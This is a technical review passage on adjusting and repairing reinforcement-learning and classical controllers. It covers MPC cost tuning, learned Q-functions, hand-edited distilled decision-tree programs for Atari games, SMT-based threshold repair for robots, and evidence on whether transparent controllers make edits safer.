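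A more basic difficulty is that calculating ĉ requires Q* and V*, and anyone who had those would already know the best policy. The theorem shows only that suitable costs exist. In practice, an engineer picks a cost formula with adjustable parameters and lets RL tune them on real data. Gros and Zanon say that in most practical cases no setting of these parameters matches ĉ exactly, so the tuned planner will be an approximation.

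For the cart, changing only the end weight w is enough to correct the controller. If it plans one step ahead with the wrong model x + u and the original stage cost, its gain is w / (1 + w). With w = 1.618 this is the old gain of 0.618, and with w = 3.562 it is 0.781, the ideal gain for the weak actuator. This is simpler than the theorem's construction, but Gros and Zanon note that it is enough for the first action of the plan to be right. Anand and colleagues state the same condition for policies trained in a simulator, where the best action in the simulation must be the best real action in every state. The predicted and real costs can still differ. From x = 1, the planner predicts a cost of 1.781, while the real cost is 2.562.

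### What the weights mean afterwards

An end weight of 1.618 clearly represented the cost of the remaining distance. The weight of 3.562 compensates for a weak motor. The designers' preferences have not changed, but someone who finds 3.562 in the settings file could easily conclude that they now care more than twice as much about finishing near the mark.

The theorem's own construction is even more misleading to read. For the cart it gives the stage cost

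x² − 2.562xu − 0.921u²

which appears to reward effort, although the designers still want to penalise it.

Such a weight is right only for the model and horizon it was tuned with. Extending the lookahead to two steps lowers the gain from 0.781 to 0.640 and raises the real cost to 2.622. A longer lookahead remedied a stale value function when the model was correct, but here it makes the controller rely more on a wrong model. Correcting the model instead, while leaving the weight at 3.562, raises the gain to 0.942 and the cost to 2.621. Both changes look like improvements, but each undoes more than two thirds of the cost reduction from tuning.

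Even when the model is accurate, a planner's weights do not simply list the designers' preferences. Only their ratios matter, because multiplying them all by ten leaves every plan unchanged. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) therefore fixes one weight when it tunes its MPC controllers, then uses an automatic search to try 40 settings of the other weights and the horizon. It judges each setting by a separate evaluation cost. Engineers could usefully copy this separation, because the evaluation cost records what the designers want and the planner's weights are whatever settings achieve it. If the same weights serve both purposes, the next person to tune the controller may overwrite the only record of the goal.

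### Experiments with learned planner parameters

Gros and Zanon tested their approach on two simulated systems. In the first, the planner had to hold a quantity at its lower limit while random disturbances missing from its model kept pushing it below. Q-learning adjusted the planner's model, cost function and limits until it avoided most of the heavily penalised violations. Learning mainly added a constant offset to the model's predictions and a slope to the cost function, and did not bring the model closer to the real dynamics. When the researchers held the model fixed, learning tightened the limits instead and performed less well.

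The second system was an industrial evaporator with a minimum product concentration. The tuned planner kept the concentration further above the minimum and reduced the total cost by about 7 per cent compared with an established tuning method. When Gros and Zanon made the simulated plant match the planner's model exactly, learning left the parameters almost unchanged, which supports the view that learning had been compensating for the mismatch. However, when learning began from a naive starting point, the parameters had not settled after 100,000 samples. Gros and Zanon also had difficulties with Q-learning in some cases, and the method doesn't guarantee the best parameters.

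One version of their algorithm learns the new parameters in a copy of the planner while the old planner keeps running the machine. The engineer can check the copy before switching to it.

*Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tunes a walking controller so that the planner's predicted costs match the long-run costs observed when it runs. It compares hand-tuned and learned parameters with the same horizon and constraints. The mismatch fell quickly in the early rounds. The weights in the planner's end score rose considerably, the torque penalties also rose, and the weights on tracking the swinging foot's planned path fell slightly. The higher end weights resemble the cart's but may have a different cause, because a planner with a short horizon needs its end score to cover everything that happens later, even if its model is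 perfect. The tests were in simulation, so they don't show how the learned weights would perform on a real humanoid.

Other methods change the weights while the machine is running. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026), a neural network chooses new cost weights for each situation and leaves the model and constraints unchanged. RL can train this network from the results of whole runs alone. To reduce the data needed, the paper also differentiates through the planner's calculation to find how each weight affects the chosen action, and uses this as limited guidance. An engineer can still read the controller's constraints but has no fixed effort weight to edit, because the network resets it for each situation.

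RL can tune the horizon, the end score and the model in the same way. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that this flexibility requires more computation and creates new safety risks.

### A learned Q-function and a planner in a cooling plant

An earlier study, *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC* (Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023), compares a planner against a structured value function that needs no model at run time. It simulates a plant that supplies a campus with chilled water. The plant has up to seven chillers, a cooling tower and a storage tank, so it can chill water when electricity is cheap and use it when the price rises. Every ten minutes the controller chooses how many chillers to run and sets four flow rates.

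The RL controller uses a quadratic Q-function with 36 parameters. The researchers chose its terms from knowledge of the plant, for example by including the product of two quantities only if one physically affects the other. At each step the controller picks the command with the lowest estimated cost. The MPC controller plans 24 hours ahead. A set of hand-written rules served as the baseline. These are the results for one simulated week:

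| Controller | Electricity cost | Chiller switches | Typical error in cooling supplied | Computing time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | $3,308 | 45 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Learned Q-function | $2,752 | 114 | 1.85 kW | 0.32 seconds |
| MPC | $2,709 | 65 | 61.38 kW | 27.33 seconds |

The paper ranks the controllers on switching differently in different places. The average cooling load was 1,313 kW, so even the largest error was acceptable. The RL controller nearly matched the planner's savings, although the planner had a perfect model and perfect forecasts of weather, demand and prices. Guo and colleagues do not say how much worse the planner would do without that perfect information, which is what someone with a faulty model would most want to know.

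Frequently switching chillers on and off wears them out. The first version of the MPC controller switched them extremely often, and the researchers fixed this by smoothing the planned number of chillers and then replanning the other commands. The RL controller's training objective did not include switching. To fix that properly, they would have to add a penalty and retrain, because none of the controller's 36 numbers is a separate penalty for switching.

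Training was also unpredictable, despite the small number of parameters. Guo and colleagues describe considerable trial and error. The best policy came from the 26th of 50 rounds of improvement, and they had to test the successive policies in simulation to find it.

### Computing time

A policy network needs one quick calculation for each action, whereas a planner has to solve an optimisation problem. Solving it in 27 seconds is fast enough for a plant that acts every ten minutes. But the race car that As and colleagues fine-tuned acts 60 times a second, so a planner would have less than 17 milliseconds to choose each action.

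Extra lookahead helps, but with rollout, the number of states from which the controller must simulate the old policy grows exponentially with the number of lookahead steps. Bertsekas suggests cutting the simulations short and adding an approximate value at the end, or running them in parallel. If the machine has only a few known conditions, such as three standard loads, the engineer can instead prepare a controller for each and switch between them.

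### Errors that attract the planner

A planner searches for the action sequence with the lowest estimated cost, so it tends to choose states whose cost the value function underestimates. Suppose the engineer has refreshed the weak cart's value function to 2.645x², but the network that stores it wrongly gives a cost of 0 at x = 1.2, a position the cart never visited in training. Without this error, the best one-step plan from x = 1 would have an estimated cost of 2.592. With it, a push of 0.4 away from the mark leads to x = 1.2 and has an estimated cost of 1 + 0.16 + 0 = 1.16. The planner chooses this push and then keeps the cart at 1.2 for ever, at a cost of 1.44 per step. The same error would not affect the old policy, which doesn't use the value function while it runs.

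With three steps of lookahead, the cost of a plan that ends at 1.2 includes three steps spent far from the mark. From x = 1, such a plan costs at least 2.991, compared with 2.566 for returning to the mark, so the cart escapes the trap. Overcoming a larger error would require a longer horizon, which would also let the planner reach more distant errors.

Bertsekas says lookahead usually fails because the value assigned to the state where it stops is too far from the optimal value. He recommends a more powerful network or more lookahead, and warns that no amount of data will help if the network is too simple to represent the values. An engineer can also constrain plans to end in states the training data cover, and retrain the value function on the states the planner visits.

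## Editing rules, programs and gains by hand

Some controllers are small enough for an engineer to correct by changing one rule or one number. The change takes effect as soon as the controller restarts, without training or new data. But the engineer has to find the right line or parameter, and a change that cures one fault can easily cause another. A careful edit has five steps:

1. Obtain a readable controller, either by training one directly or by extracting it from a network.
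2. Check that it behaves like the original, including the fault.
3. Find the rule or parameter behind the fault.
4. Change it.
5. Test the new version on the fault and on the cases that already worked.

The second step is easy to neglect. After extraction, the readable controller replaces the network on the machine, so the machine loses any skill that the extraction didn't capture. If the network's fault is also missing from the readable controller, the two controllers differ in ways the engineer doesn't yet understand.

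### From a network to a short program

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that distils a trained network into a decision tree and prints the tree as a Python program. The tree-fitting algorithm starts from examples of states and the network's action in each. It tries many tests, such as whether a ball is above a certain height, and keeps the one that best separates the actions. It then repeats this within each of the two resulting groups until the tree reaches a size limit.

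Examples from the network's own runs are not enough. The tree makes mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never visited and for which there are no examples. INTERPRETER therefore uses Dagger, a standard imitation procedure:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and its actions.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree and record the states that it visits.
4. Compute what the network would have done in those states, and add the answers to the examples.
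5. Fit a new tree to all the examples and return to step 3.

Kohler and colleagues fitted ten trees in this way, adding 10,000 steps of data each time, and kept the one that performed best. The whole process takes a few minutes. They also tried weighting the examples by how much the critic estimated a wrong action would reduce the return, but this made little difference.

Most of the examples are Atari games, in which the program receives the positions of objects instead of the pixels. The program's tests can use the difference between two inputs. In Pong, the useful quantity is the height of the paddle relative to the ball, and a tree that tests one input at a time needs many tests to approximate it. Trees limited to single inputs performed far worse than the network on every game. With difference tests and 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the network on six of eight games, but they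 could not control two simulated legged robots, Walker2d and Hopper.

A tree can resemble the cart's policy and still fail. Suppose a tree divides the positions from −1 to 1 into four equal ranges and uses the policy's average push in each, which is 0.464 towards the mark in the outer ranges and 0.155 in the inner ones. In the original simulator, the cart goes from 1 to 0.536 and then to 0.073. It then alternates between 0.073 and −0.082 forever, because the tree has no push small enough to stop it at the mark. The total cost is therefore infinite, even though no push differs from the original by more than 0.155. The engineer therefore has to run the program and compare its returns over whole runs with the network's, as well as comparing their actions.

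### Adding a missing goal

In the Atari game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine. The manual tells players to rescue divers, but the game gives points for shooting enemies and none for collecting a diver. Because of this reward gap, the trained network and the program distilled from it both shot sharks but did not bring the divers they had collected to the surface. The divers were not among the inputs that Kohler and colleagues list as having the most influence on the program's decisions.

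They corrected this by adding one line at the start of the 32-node program:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

The share of cases in which the submarine saved at least one diver rose from 18.6 to 98.5 per cent.

Because the new line comes first, it overrides every later rule whenever its condition holds. Of the 13 other outcomes in the program, 11 fire the submarine's gun and most also steer sideways. The new line does neither, so the submarine rises even if a shark is directly above it. Shooting earns points, so the edit could well lower the game score. Kohler and colleagues judge the edit by the divers saved, which shows that it fixed the fault but not whether it made play worse in other ways. Comparing the scores and the number of submarines lost would help show that. Returning "UPFIRE", which the program already uses elsewhere, might preserve more of the score.

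Before running an edited program, the engineer can feed logged states to the original and edited versions and list the states where their actions differ. This takes seconds and shows how often the edit changes the action, but not what happens afterwards, because the new actions lead to states not in the log.

Readable code can still be hard to understand. A reader cannot tell from the name `diver_0` whether the diver is in the water or already aboard, and an edit based on the wrong guess would send the submarine up at the wrong times. Another test in the same program subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height. The result has no obvious physical meaning, so a reader cannot predict what a different threshold would do. Adding a new rule at the top is tempting partly because it does not require understanding the old ones.

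### Replacing a misleading input

One of the Pong program's six tests used the height of the opponent's paddle, a fault that did not show in ordinary play. In training, the opponent follows the ball so closely that the heights of the paddle and the ball are 99.9 per cent correlated, so a policy can score equally well using either.

The fault appears in a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. One branch of the program moves the paddle one way if the opponent's vertical position is at most 0.25 and the other way otherwise. While the opponent stands still, this branch always moves the paddle in the same direction, wherever the ball goes.

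Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` in that test. The edited program played as well as before in the original game and no longer got worse in the modified one. The edit hardly matters in the original game because the two heights are nearly always on the same side of the threshold. (Replacing one input with the other while keeping the threshold works only if both have the same scale.)

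More testing or training in the original game would probably not have revealed the fault, because the data there barely distinguish the right input from the wrong one. Someone who reads the program can see that the opponent's position shouldn't matter, and can then build a test that distinguishes the two inputs.

According to Kohler and colleagues, Delfosse and colleagues had corrected the same Pong fault in 2024 by hiding the opponent and training a new network. Their agents, called SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents), base decisions only on named concepts, such as the distance between two objects. Editing the program is much quicker than retraining, but the editor has to find every rule that uses the unwanted input, while retraining without that input ensures that no rule can depend on it.

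Fixing some faults requires changing a program's structure rather than a single line. In Tennis, which adds a second dimension to Pong, no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network. Kohler and colleagues distilled two 32-node programs, one for when the player is above the net and one for when it is below, and wrote a rule that chooses between them by comparing the players' heights on the screen. The two programs together did better than a single program with either 32 or 64 nodes.

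### Letting a solver choose the thresholds

An engineer often knows what the robot should have done but not which number prevented it. This is common with state machines, where each state runs a controller for one skill, such as going to a ball or kicking it, and hand-written rules with numeric thresholds decide when to switch. With the method in *Interactive Robot Transition Repair With SMT* (Holtz, Guha and Biswas, 2018), the engineer only has to mark a moment in the log when the robot was in the wrong state and name the right one. A program then finds new thresholds using an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which searches for numbers that make a logical formula true.

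In their worked example, a soccer robot kept approaching the ball when it should have kicked. The rule for kicking has four conditions, two of which depend on a maximum distance D, set to 80:

| Condition for kicking | Logged value | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aiming error below a margin | 3° | 3.6° | Yes |
| Distance to the ball below D | 50 | 80 | Yes |
| Sideways distance to the ball below 0.5D | 40 | 40 | No |
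| Time since the last kick above a minimum | 3 | 2 | Yes |

The program fills in the logged values, leaving only the thresholds unknown. The solver then finds the smallest change that makes all four conditions true, which is to raise D to 80.5. The factor 0.5 is the sine of a viewing angle, which is also a parameter, but this solver cannot change numbers inside a sine.

Several corrections may conflict, so the solver doesn't have to satisfy them all. It minimises

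the sum of the changes to the thresholds + H × the number of corrections left unsatisfied

where H is a penalty that the engineer chooses. In the example H is 1. If the ball had been 42 to the side, D would have had to exceed 84. That change costs more than 4, so the solver would have paid the penalty of 1 and left the robot as it was. The sum also adds angles in radians to distances, so a change of 0.5 in D counts as much as turning the aiming margin from 3.6° into more than 30°. It is sensible to rescale the parameters first, so that a change of 1 is equally drastic for each.

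The longer version of this work, Holtz, Guha and Biswas (2020), in *SMT-based Robot Transition Repair*, adds a fourth robot to the three in the original. Each row of the table comes from thousands of simulated tests, and the expert had 30 minutes to tune the parameters by hand:

| Simulated robot | Parameters | Corrections | Success at first | After expert tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
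| Soccer attacker | 12 | 2 | 42% | 44% | 89% |
| Soccer player that deflects passes | 5 | 3 | 1% | 65% | 80% |
| Robot that docks with a charger | 9 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Car that overtakes slower traffic | 5 | 2 | 50.4% | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Two or three corrections were enough because the rules were sound and only the numbers were wrong. In another test, with six attacker parameters, an exhaustive search also reached 89 per cent but took 1,300 hours of computing time, while the solver took a hundredth of a second.

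In the most relevant test, Holtz and colleagues tuned the attacker until it did well in a simulator, then tried it on a real robot with 18 ball positions and five attempts at each. It scored in about 25 per cent of attempts. Three corrections raised this to 73 per cent, and two more raised it to about 86 per cent. A more complex attacker, which the team had tuned extensively for a competition, scored in about 76 per cent of attempts on the same test. The ten-point lead over that attacker could be due to chance, but the rise from 25 per cent is too large for that. However, the corrections were based on logs from the same test, so the real-robot result is weak evidence of how the corrected attacker would do with new ball positions.

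People wrote these state machines, and no RL was involved. A distilled tree also consists of rules with thresholds, so the method might work on one too, but neither paper tests this.

### Repairs that spoil other cases

Delaying an action is harder than triggering it. If the attacker kicks too early and the engineer marks that moment as "don't kick", the solver finds thresholds that prevent a kick at that moment, but the robot kicks one step later. In a simulated test by Holtz and colleagues, such a correction barely changed the success rate, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent.

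The remedy is to continue the run in a simulator from the marked moment until the engineer says that the robot should kick. In the test, this gave 26 moments at which it should not kick and one at which it should. The repaired robot waited as intended but did worse in other parts of the field, and its success rate was 78.3 per cent. Two additions solved this problem. Restricting the solver to changing one condition of the kicking rule raised success to 82.4 per cent. Giving it 20 successful kicks as further constraints raised it to 82.6 per cent.

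Engineers can keep a file of good decisions and check each new version against it, whatever kind of edit they make. The simulated continuation needs more care, because if the simulator's ball rolls too far, the engineer will pick the wrong moment to kick and the solver will fit the thresholds to that mistake.

When corrections conflict, the method can also offer several repairs. Given ten partly conflicting corrections, it produced three repairs. Two raised the success rate from about 30 per cent to about 85 per cent, and the third raised it to 80 per cent. The third behaved differently near the sides of the goal, so an engineer who cared most about that area might reasonably choose it.

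### Weights for a traffic light

Another way to make edits predictable is to restrict the form of the controller before training. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020), in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy*, calculate a score for every permitted combination of green lights and choose the highest. They call a score function g "regulatable" if it is monotone in every input sᵢ:

∂g/∂sᵢ ≥ 0 in all traffic conditions, or ∂g/∂sᵢ ≤ 0 in all traffic conditions

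A longer queue may therefore raise a score or lower it, but never do one in light traffic and the other in heavy traffic.

Their example has two combinations. The westbound combination scores 22.53 and stays green. The largest part of its score, 11.04, comes from the speed of cars approaching in the left-turn lane. The eastbound combination scores 19.31, of which 5.32 comes from the queue in its left-turn lane. If that lane is too short and its queue blocks the road, an engineer can raise the weight on that queue. An increase of just over 60 per cent would turn the eastbound light green at this moment.

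In any given traffic state, the higher weight can only help the eastbound cars. Its effect over a whole day is harder to predict, because westbound cars wait longer and their growing queue raises the other score. Ault and colleagues argue that such edits are intuitive, but they tested only trained weights. The function for the junction they studied has 352 parameters, so the engineer also needs good labels to find the right parameter.

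Their training method is a form of distillation that runs alongside RL. A deep network learns the Q-values, and the simple function learns to imitate it. Training the simple function to match the network's values worked badly, because it couldn't represent them. Training it only to pick the same best action worked much better. In a simulation of a busy junction in Utah with recorded traffic, the simple function reduced delays by up to 19.4 per cent compared with a common type of sensor-driven controller, though the deep network did better.

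### Fuzzy rules and equations

A fuzzy controller consists of rules that apply to a greater or lesser degree. In Hein, Limmer and Runkler (2020), *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning*, each rule has a centre in the state space and an output. The closer the state is to a rule's centre, the more weight mᵢ the rule gets, and the action is a weighted average:

action = tanh( α × Σ mᵢoᵢ / Σ mᵢ )

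where oᵢ is the output of rule i, and α sets how strongly the controller reacts overall. The function tanh keeps the action between −1 and 1.

Averaging the rules makes the controller smooth, but it also spreads the effect of editing one rule to other positions. Suppose the cart has two rules, "near 1, push −1" and "near −1, push +1", whose weights fall off as bell curves with a width of 1, and α is 0.618. Near the mark, this is almost the old policy. An engineer who wants a harder push on the right changes the first output from −1 to −1.2. Both rules have equal weight at the mark, so the average there changes from zero to −0.1, and the cart settles at −0.091 instead of at the mark. Raising α avoids this because it scales every push without moving the balance point.

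Hein and colleagues also search for short algebraic equations that give the action directly. Their algorithm learns from recorded data, without a neural policy to imitate, and returns several equations that trade off simplicity and performance. An equation learned only from human players' data balanced a pole on a real cart on the first attempt. An engineer can read such an equation, but its constants have no predefined roles, so the engineer may still have to experiment to learn what each one does.

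### PID gains

The most common hand-tuned controllers in industry are PID controllers, whose output has proportional, integral and derivative parts. Hein and colleagues cite a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers had this structure. If e is the difference between the target and the measured value, the output is

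u = k_P e + k_I × (accumulated e) + k_D × (rate of change of e)

In a PID controller, the proportional term reacts to the present error, the integral term removes errors that persist, and the derivative term damps fast movements. With a target of 0, the cart's policy is a PID controller with k_P = 0.618 and the other two gains equal to zero. On the sloping floor, where the cart came to rest 0.162 from its mark, an engineer would know to add a small integral gain. The integral term would then grow until it supplied the constant push of 0.1 that cancels the slope, and the cart would come to rest on its mark.

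The same controller can have different parameters, which matters for edits. Lakhani, Chowdhury and Lu (2021), in *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

u = K_p × [ e + (accumulated e) / τ_I + τ_D × (rate of change of e) ]

Raising K_p by a quarter here raises all three parts by a quarter. To raise only the proportional part, the engineer must also multiply τ_I by 1.25 and divide τ_D by 1.25.

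Hein and colleagues describe a classical method of tuning the cart-pole controller by hand as feasible but laborious, because it requires running many simulations and examining each one closely. Lakhani and colleagues let RL choose the gains, but they add a safeguard that is just as useful for manual tuning. They first run a cautious, stable controller and record its total error. During each later trial, a supervisor adds up the error so far and switches to the cautious controller if the sum exceeds the recorded total. In their simulations, the process remained stable throughout the search.

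When the weak cart starts at x = 1 under the old policy, its squared distances from zero add up to 1.914. If someone mistakenly types in a gain of 5, the first push moves the cart from 1 to −1.5, and the sum is already 3.25. The supervisor then switches to the old policy, which brings the cart back toward zero. This limits the damage to one bad push, but a machine that can break in one step would also need a limit on the gain.

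### Why doubling the gain is a mistake

For the weak cart, the obvious edit is to double the gain to 1.236, which makes the real cart move exactly as the simulated one did. An engineer who compares the two trajectories would call this a perfect repair, but it costs more than leaving the policy alone:

| Gain | Cost of distance | Cost of effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (unchanged) | 1.914 | 0.731 | 2.645 |
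| 0.781 (best) | 1.591 | 0.970 | 2.562 |
| 1.236 (doubled) | 1.171 | 1.789 | 2.960 |

If the real motor moves the cart only half as far per unit of push as the simulated motor did, doubling the gain reproduces the simulated motion. The distance penalty is then the same as in the simulator, but the effort penalty is four times as large. The simulated motion was the best compromise between the two penalties when one unit of push moved the cart one unit. With the weaker motor, a slower approach is better.

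Any gain between 0.618 and 0.974 improves on the old policy. An engineer who knows only that the motor is weak can therefore safely raise the gain by a quarter, which happens to recover almost all of the avoidable loss. An engineer who knows a parameter's role can tell which number to change and in which direction. The right amount depends on both the reward and the machine, and takes a calculation or a few trials to find.

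Matching the simulator would be right if the reward did not penalize effort. The best gain would then be 1 in the simulator and 2 on the real cart, because those gains would bring the cart to the mark in one step. Matching would also be right if the designers cared about the motion itself, as with a humanoid that has to copy a dance.

### Help from language models

An engineer can use a language model to explain a distilled program or suggest an edit. Kohler and colleagues describe two earlier systems that rely on language models, INSIGHT to explain policies made of polynomial equations and SCoBots to help define the range of possible rules. They warn that an explanation may come from the language model's prior knowledge of the task rather than from the policy itself. They suggest explaining their own programs with language models, but also call for tests of the explanations' accuracy.

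Most descriptions of Pong suggest that the paddle follows the ball. A model's explanation based on those descriptions would sound right but miss the fault, which was the one test that used the opponent's position.

The engineer can check a language model's explanation of a program by replacing names such as `Ball.y` with neutral ones and seeing whether the explanation stays the same. They can also give the model some logged states, ask which action the program would choose, and run the program to compare. An edit suggested by the model should be tested like one written by a person, starting with a list of the logged states in which it changes the action. Because the model makes candidate edits easier to produce, the file of good decisions has to be large enough for the engineer to identify and reject bad edits.

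## Does a transparent structure make adjustment safer and more predictable?

An engineer can change a line of a distilled program in seconds, and the edits to the Seaquest and Pong programs corrected the intended faults. That doesn't show that editing a program is safer than fine-tuning a network. "Safer" and "more predictable" each cover several properties, and a controller can have some of them without the others. An experimenter could measure five:

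| Question | Possible measurement |
|---|---|
| Can a person find the part behind the fault? | How often people choose a part whose change cures the fault, and how long they take |
| Can they foresee the effect of changing it? | The gap between the change in return they predicted before the test and the measured one |
| Can they confine the effect? | How much the results change on cases that already worked |
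| Can they limit the harm? | The largest loss that any permitted change could cause |
| Can they undo the change? | Whether the old actions return exactly, and how soon |

The last property hardly favours transparent controllers, because restoring a saved copy also undoes any change to a network. Restoring either kind of controller does not repair physical damage to a robot. The other four properties need more careful consideration.

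### Local edits with distant effects

A new rule in a decision tree seems easy to confine, because it applies only in states that meet its condition. The performance difference lemma, a standard result in RL theory, shows how much protection this gives. If π is the old policy and π' the edited one, then

V_π'(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E[ A_π(s₀, a₀) + γA_π(s₁, a₁) + γ²A_π(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The advantages are those of the old policy, but the states and actions come from running the new one. The proof uses the fact that A_π(s, a) equals r + γV_π(s') − V_π(s) on average. In the discounted sum of these terms along a run, the values cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, which leaves the new policy's return minus V_π(s₀).

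Suppose both policies are deterministic. In unedited states, the new policy chooses the old action, whose advantage under the old policy is zero, so the whole change in return comes from the edited states. But how often the machine visits those states depends on the new policy, and a log of the old policy cannot show it.

Suppose the weak cart's motor makes an unpleasant noise at about 0.7 from the mark, so the engineer adds a rule that sets the push to zero whenever the distance is between 0.65 and 0.75. Under the old policy, a run from x = 1 passes through 0.691 and leaves this band one step later. Comparing the two policies on logged states would therefore show one changed action per run. Skipping one push there would add a penalty of 0.691² = 0.477 for the extra step at that distance. But the edited cart stops at 0.691 and never pushes again, so it incurs this penalty at every later step.

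Confining an edit still has two benefits. First, the old and new policies act identically until a run reaches an edited state, so old logs give a fair estimate of how many runs the edit will affect. For example, a cart that starts at 0.6 never enters the band, so its run doesn't change. Second, the lemma limits the loss. If no edited action is worse than the old one by more than c, the loss is at most c times the discounted number of visits to edited states, and so never more than c / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100c, which is often too loose to be reassuring.

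Changing one readable parameter can change a policy's actions in many states. For example, a new gain changes the cart's push at every position except the mark itself, just as fine-tuning a network usually changes its actions almost everywhere.

### A safe range known in advance

For the cart, an engineer can work out which gains are safe before trying any of them. With an actuator of strength b and the policy u = −kx, the cart moves from x to

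x' = (1 − bk)x

The distance shrinks at every step if 1 − bk is between −1 and 1, which means bk must be between 0 and 2. On the weak cart, b = 0.5, so any gain k between 0 and 4 is stable. If measurements show only that b is between 0.45 and 0.55, any positive gain up to 3.6 is still stable.

Keeping the gain within the stable range prevents a runaway cart but doesn't ensure an improvement. At k = 3.9 the cart overshoots its mark at every step and takes a long time to settle, with a cost of 166 instead of 2.645.

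Whether a gain is safe depends on the plant model as well as on the gain's value. If commands arrive one step late, the cart moves by −bk times its previous position, and the distance shrinks only if bk is between 0 and 1. The upper limit on the gain therefore falls from 4 to 2. A gain of 3 looks the same in the settings file with or without the delay, but with the delay it sends the cart further and further away.

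Conversely, an engineer with the right model can do something similar for an unreadable policy. If a neural network controls the undelayed cart, the engineer can compute its push at thousands of closely spaced positions. If the push always points towards the mark and is less than 4 times the distance, every step brings the cart closer. A limit on how fast the network's output can change with position would cover the gaps. This check is practical because the cart has only one state variable. With 30 variables and only ten values of each, there would be 10³⁰ states to check, whereas control engineers can often analyse a linear feedback law with 30 gains directly. The practical advantage comes from combining a simple form with a good model of the machine.

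### The argument for transparency

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) defines an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints from its field that make it easier for people to understand. These constraints can include having few parts, having inputs that influence the output in a consistent direction, or following the laws of physics, so the definition covers many structured controllers as well as readable ones.

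Rudin and colleagues argue mainly that readable models are easier to troubleshoot. A model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reason and then fail in use. Someone who can read it has a chance of noticing, as with the Pong program's test on the opponent's paddle. When conditions change after deployment, users have to find the problem quickly, which is much harder if they can't see how the model works. People who understand a model also discover errors in the data and the objective, and correcting these improves the next version. Rudin and colleagues therefore reject the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, and say there is no scientific evidence for such a trade-off in general. They claim that reading a model lets people decide whether to trust it, not that readable models deserve trust.

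Much of the evidence from Rudin and colleagues comes from prediction, especially from tables of meaningful quantities such as medical records, where most methods do about equally well. A controller is a harder case because its mistakes affect the states that follow. Rudin and colleagues list interpretable RL among ten open challenges. They also accept that very small models almost always lose some accuracy, and that replacing a complicated function with a simpler approximation generally does too. Distillation makes this kind of replacement, so their argument supports training a readable controller directly more than distilling one.

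Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for interpretable policies in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*. They point out that a map of the inputs that influenced a decision does not show why they mattered, and that such maps can mislead. They argue that rules about recognisable objects let people detect and correct a wrong goal. They also acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition of interpretability and lacks tools for comparing, say, a tree with a program. They add that distilled trees often grow too large to understand, and that methods that train readable policies directly can be unstable.

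### People editing a teammate's decision tree

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence about people. Fifty people played Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups, with a computer-controlled partner. Each person played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the divided kitchen, a barrier forced the cooks to pass items to each other. In the open kitchen, they could work separately, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more and were easier to make together.

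Paleja and colleagues trained the partner's decision trees directly with RL. The trees used 13 yes-or-no inputs, such as whether a cook was holding something, and chose whole tasks, such as fetching an onion. Training began with 256 leaves, but after a program had removed branches that the policy could never reach, only two leaves remained for the divided kitchen and three for the open one. The researchers assigned ten people at random to each of five groups:

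| Partner | Between rounds | Significant improvement over four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | The person could edit it | Open kitchen only |
| Tree | RL fine-tuned it for five minutes, and the person saw the result | Open kitchen only |
| Tree | The person looked at it, but it did not change | None |
| Tree | The person never saw it, and it did not change | None |
| Neural network | The person never saw it, and it did not change | None |

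People in the editing group could add tests, replace inputs and change action probabilities in a tree of up to 16 leaves, with no time limit. In the last round in the open kitchen, they scored significantly higher than people who could only look at their tree. Those who could only look did not do measurably better than people who couldn't see the tree.

The neural network was nevertheless the best partner overall. In the divided kitchen, it significantly outperformed the edited trees. In the open kitchen, it beat the three kinds of tree that people could not edit, but the difference from the edited trees was not significant. The trees were weaker from the start, scoring 171 in simulation in the open kitchen, compared with 295 for the network. Two simple hand-written controllers that shared ingredients scored 408 in the open kitchen, far more than any group.

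Editing therefore helped people improve a weak policy, but the study doesn't show that it was safer or more predictable than fine-tuning. The policies had no specific fault for people to find. Nobody adjusted the network, and RL had only five minutes to adjust the tree, too little to guarantee any improvement. If the fine-tuned tree did worse in simulation, the partner kept the old one, but the hand edits had no such safeguard. Expanding a tree from three leaves to as many as 16 is also more like writing a new controller than correcting an old one.

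In the open kitchen, people familiar with decision trees improved more. Usability ratings for the editing tool averaged 58 but ranged from below 35 to above 75. The participants were 18 to 32 years old, mostly engineering students, and they edited tiny trees with meaningful inputs. A technician with a larger tree might do worse, although an engineer who knew the machine well might do better.

### Ratings and other substitutes for a test

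Kohler and colleagues also had nineteen machine-learning practitioners compare INTERPRETER's Pong program with policies from three other methods. The practitioners rated how easily they could see which inputs mattered, see how the policy used them, and check that it acted for the right reasons. INTERPRETER received the highest rating on all three.

A rating measures how well people think they understand a program, not whether they would have found the test on the opponent's paddle, predicted what replacing it would do or noticed a harmful edit. The survey also covered only one simple game and only people with specialist training. It would have been more informative to give the practitioners the faulty program and ask them to predict its moves against a stationary opponent, because their answers could have been checked.

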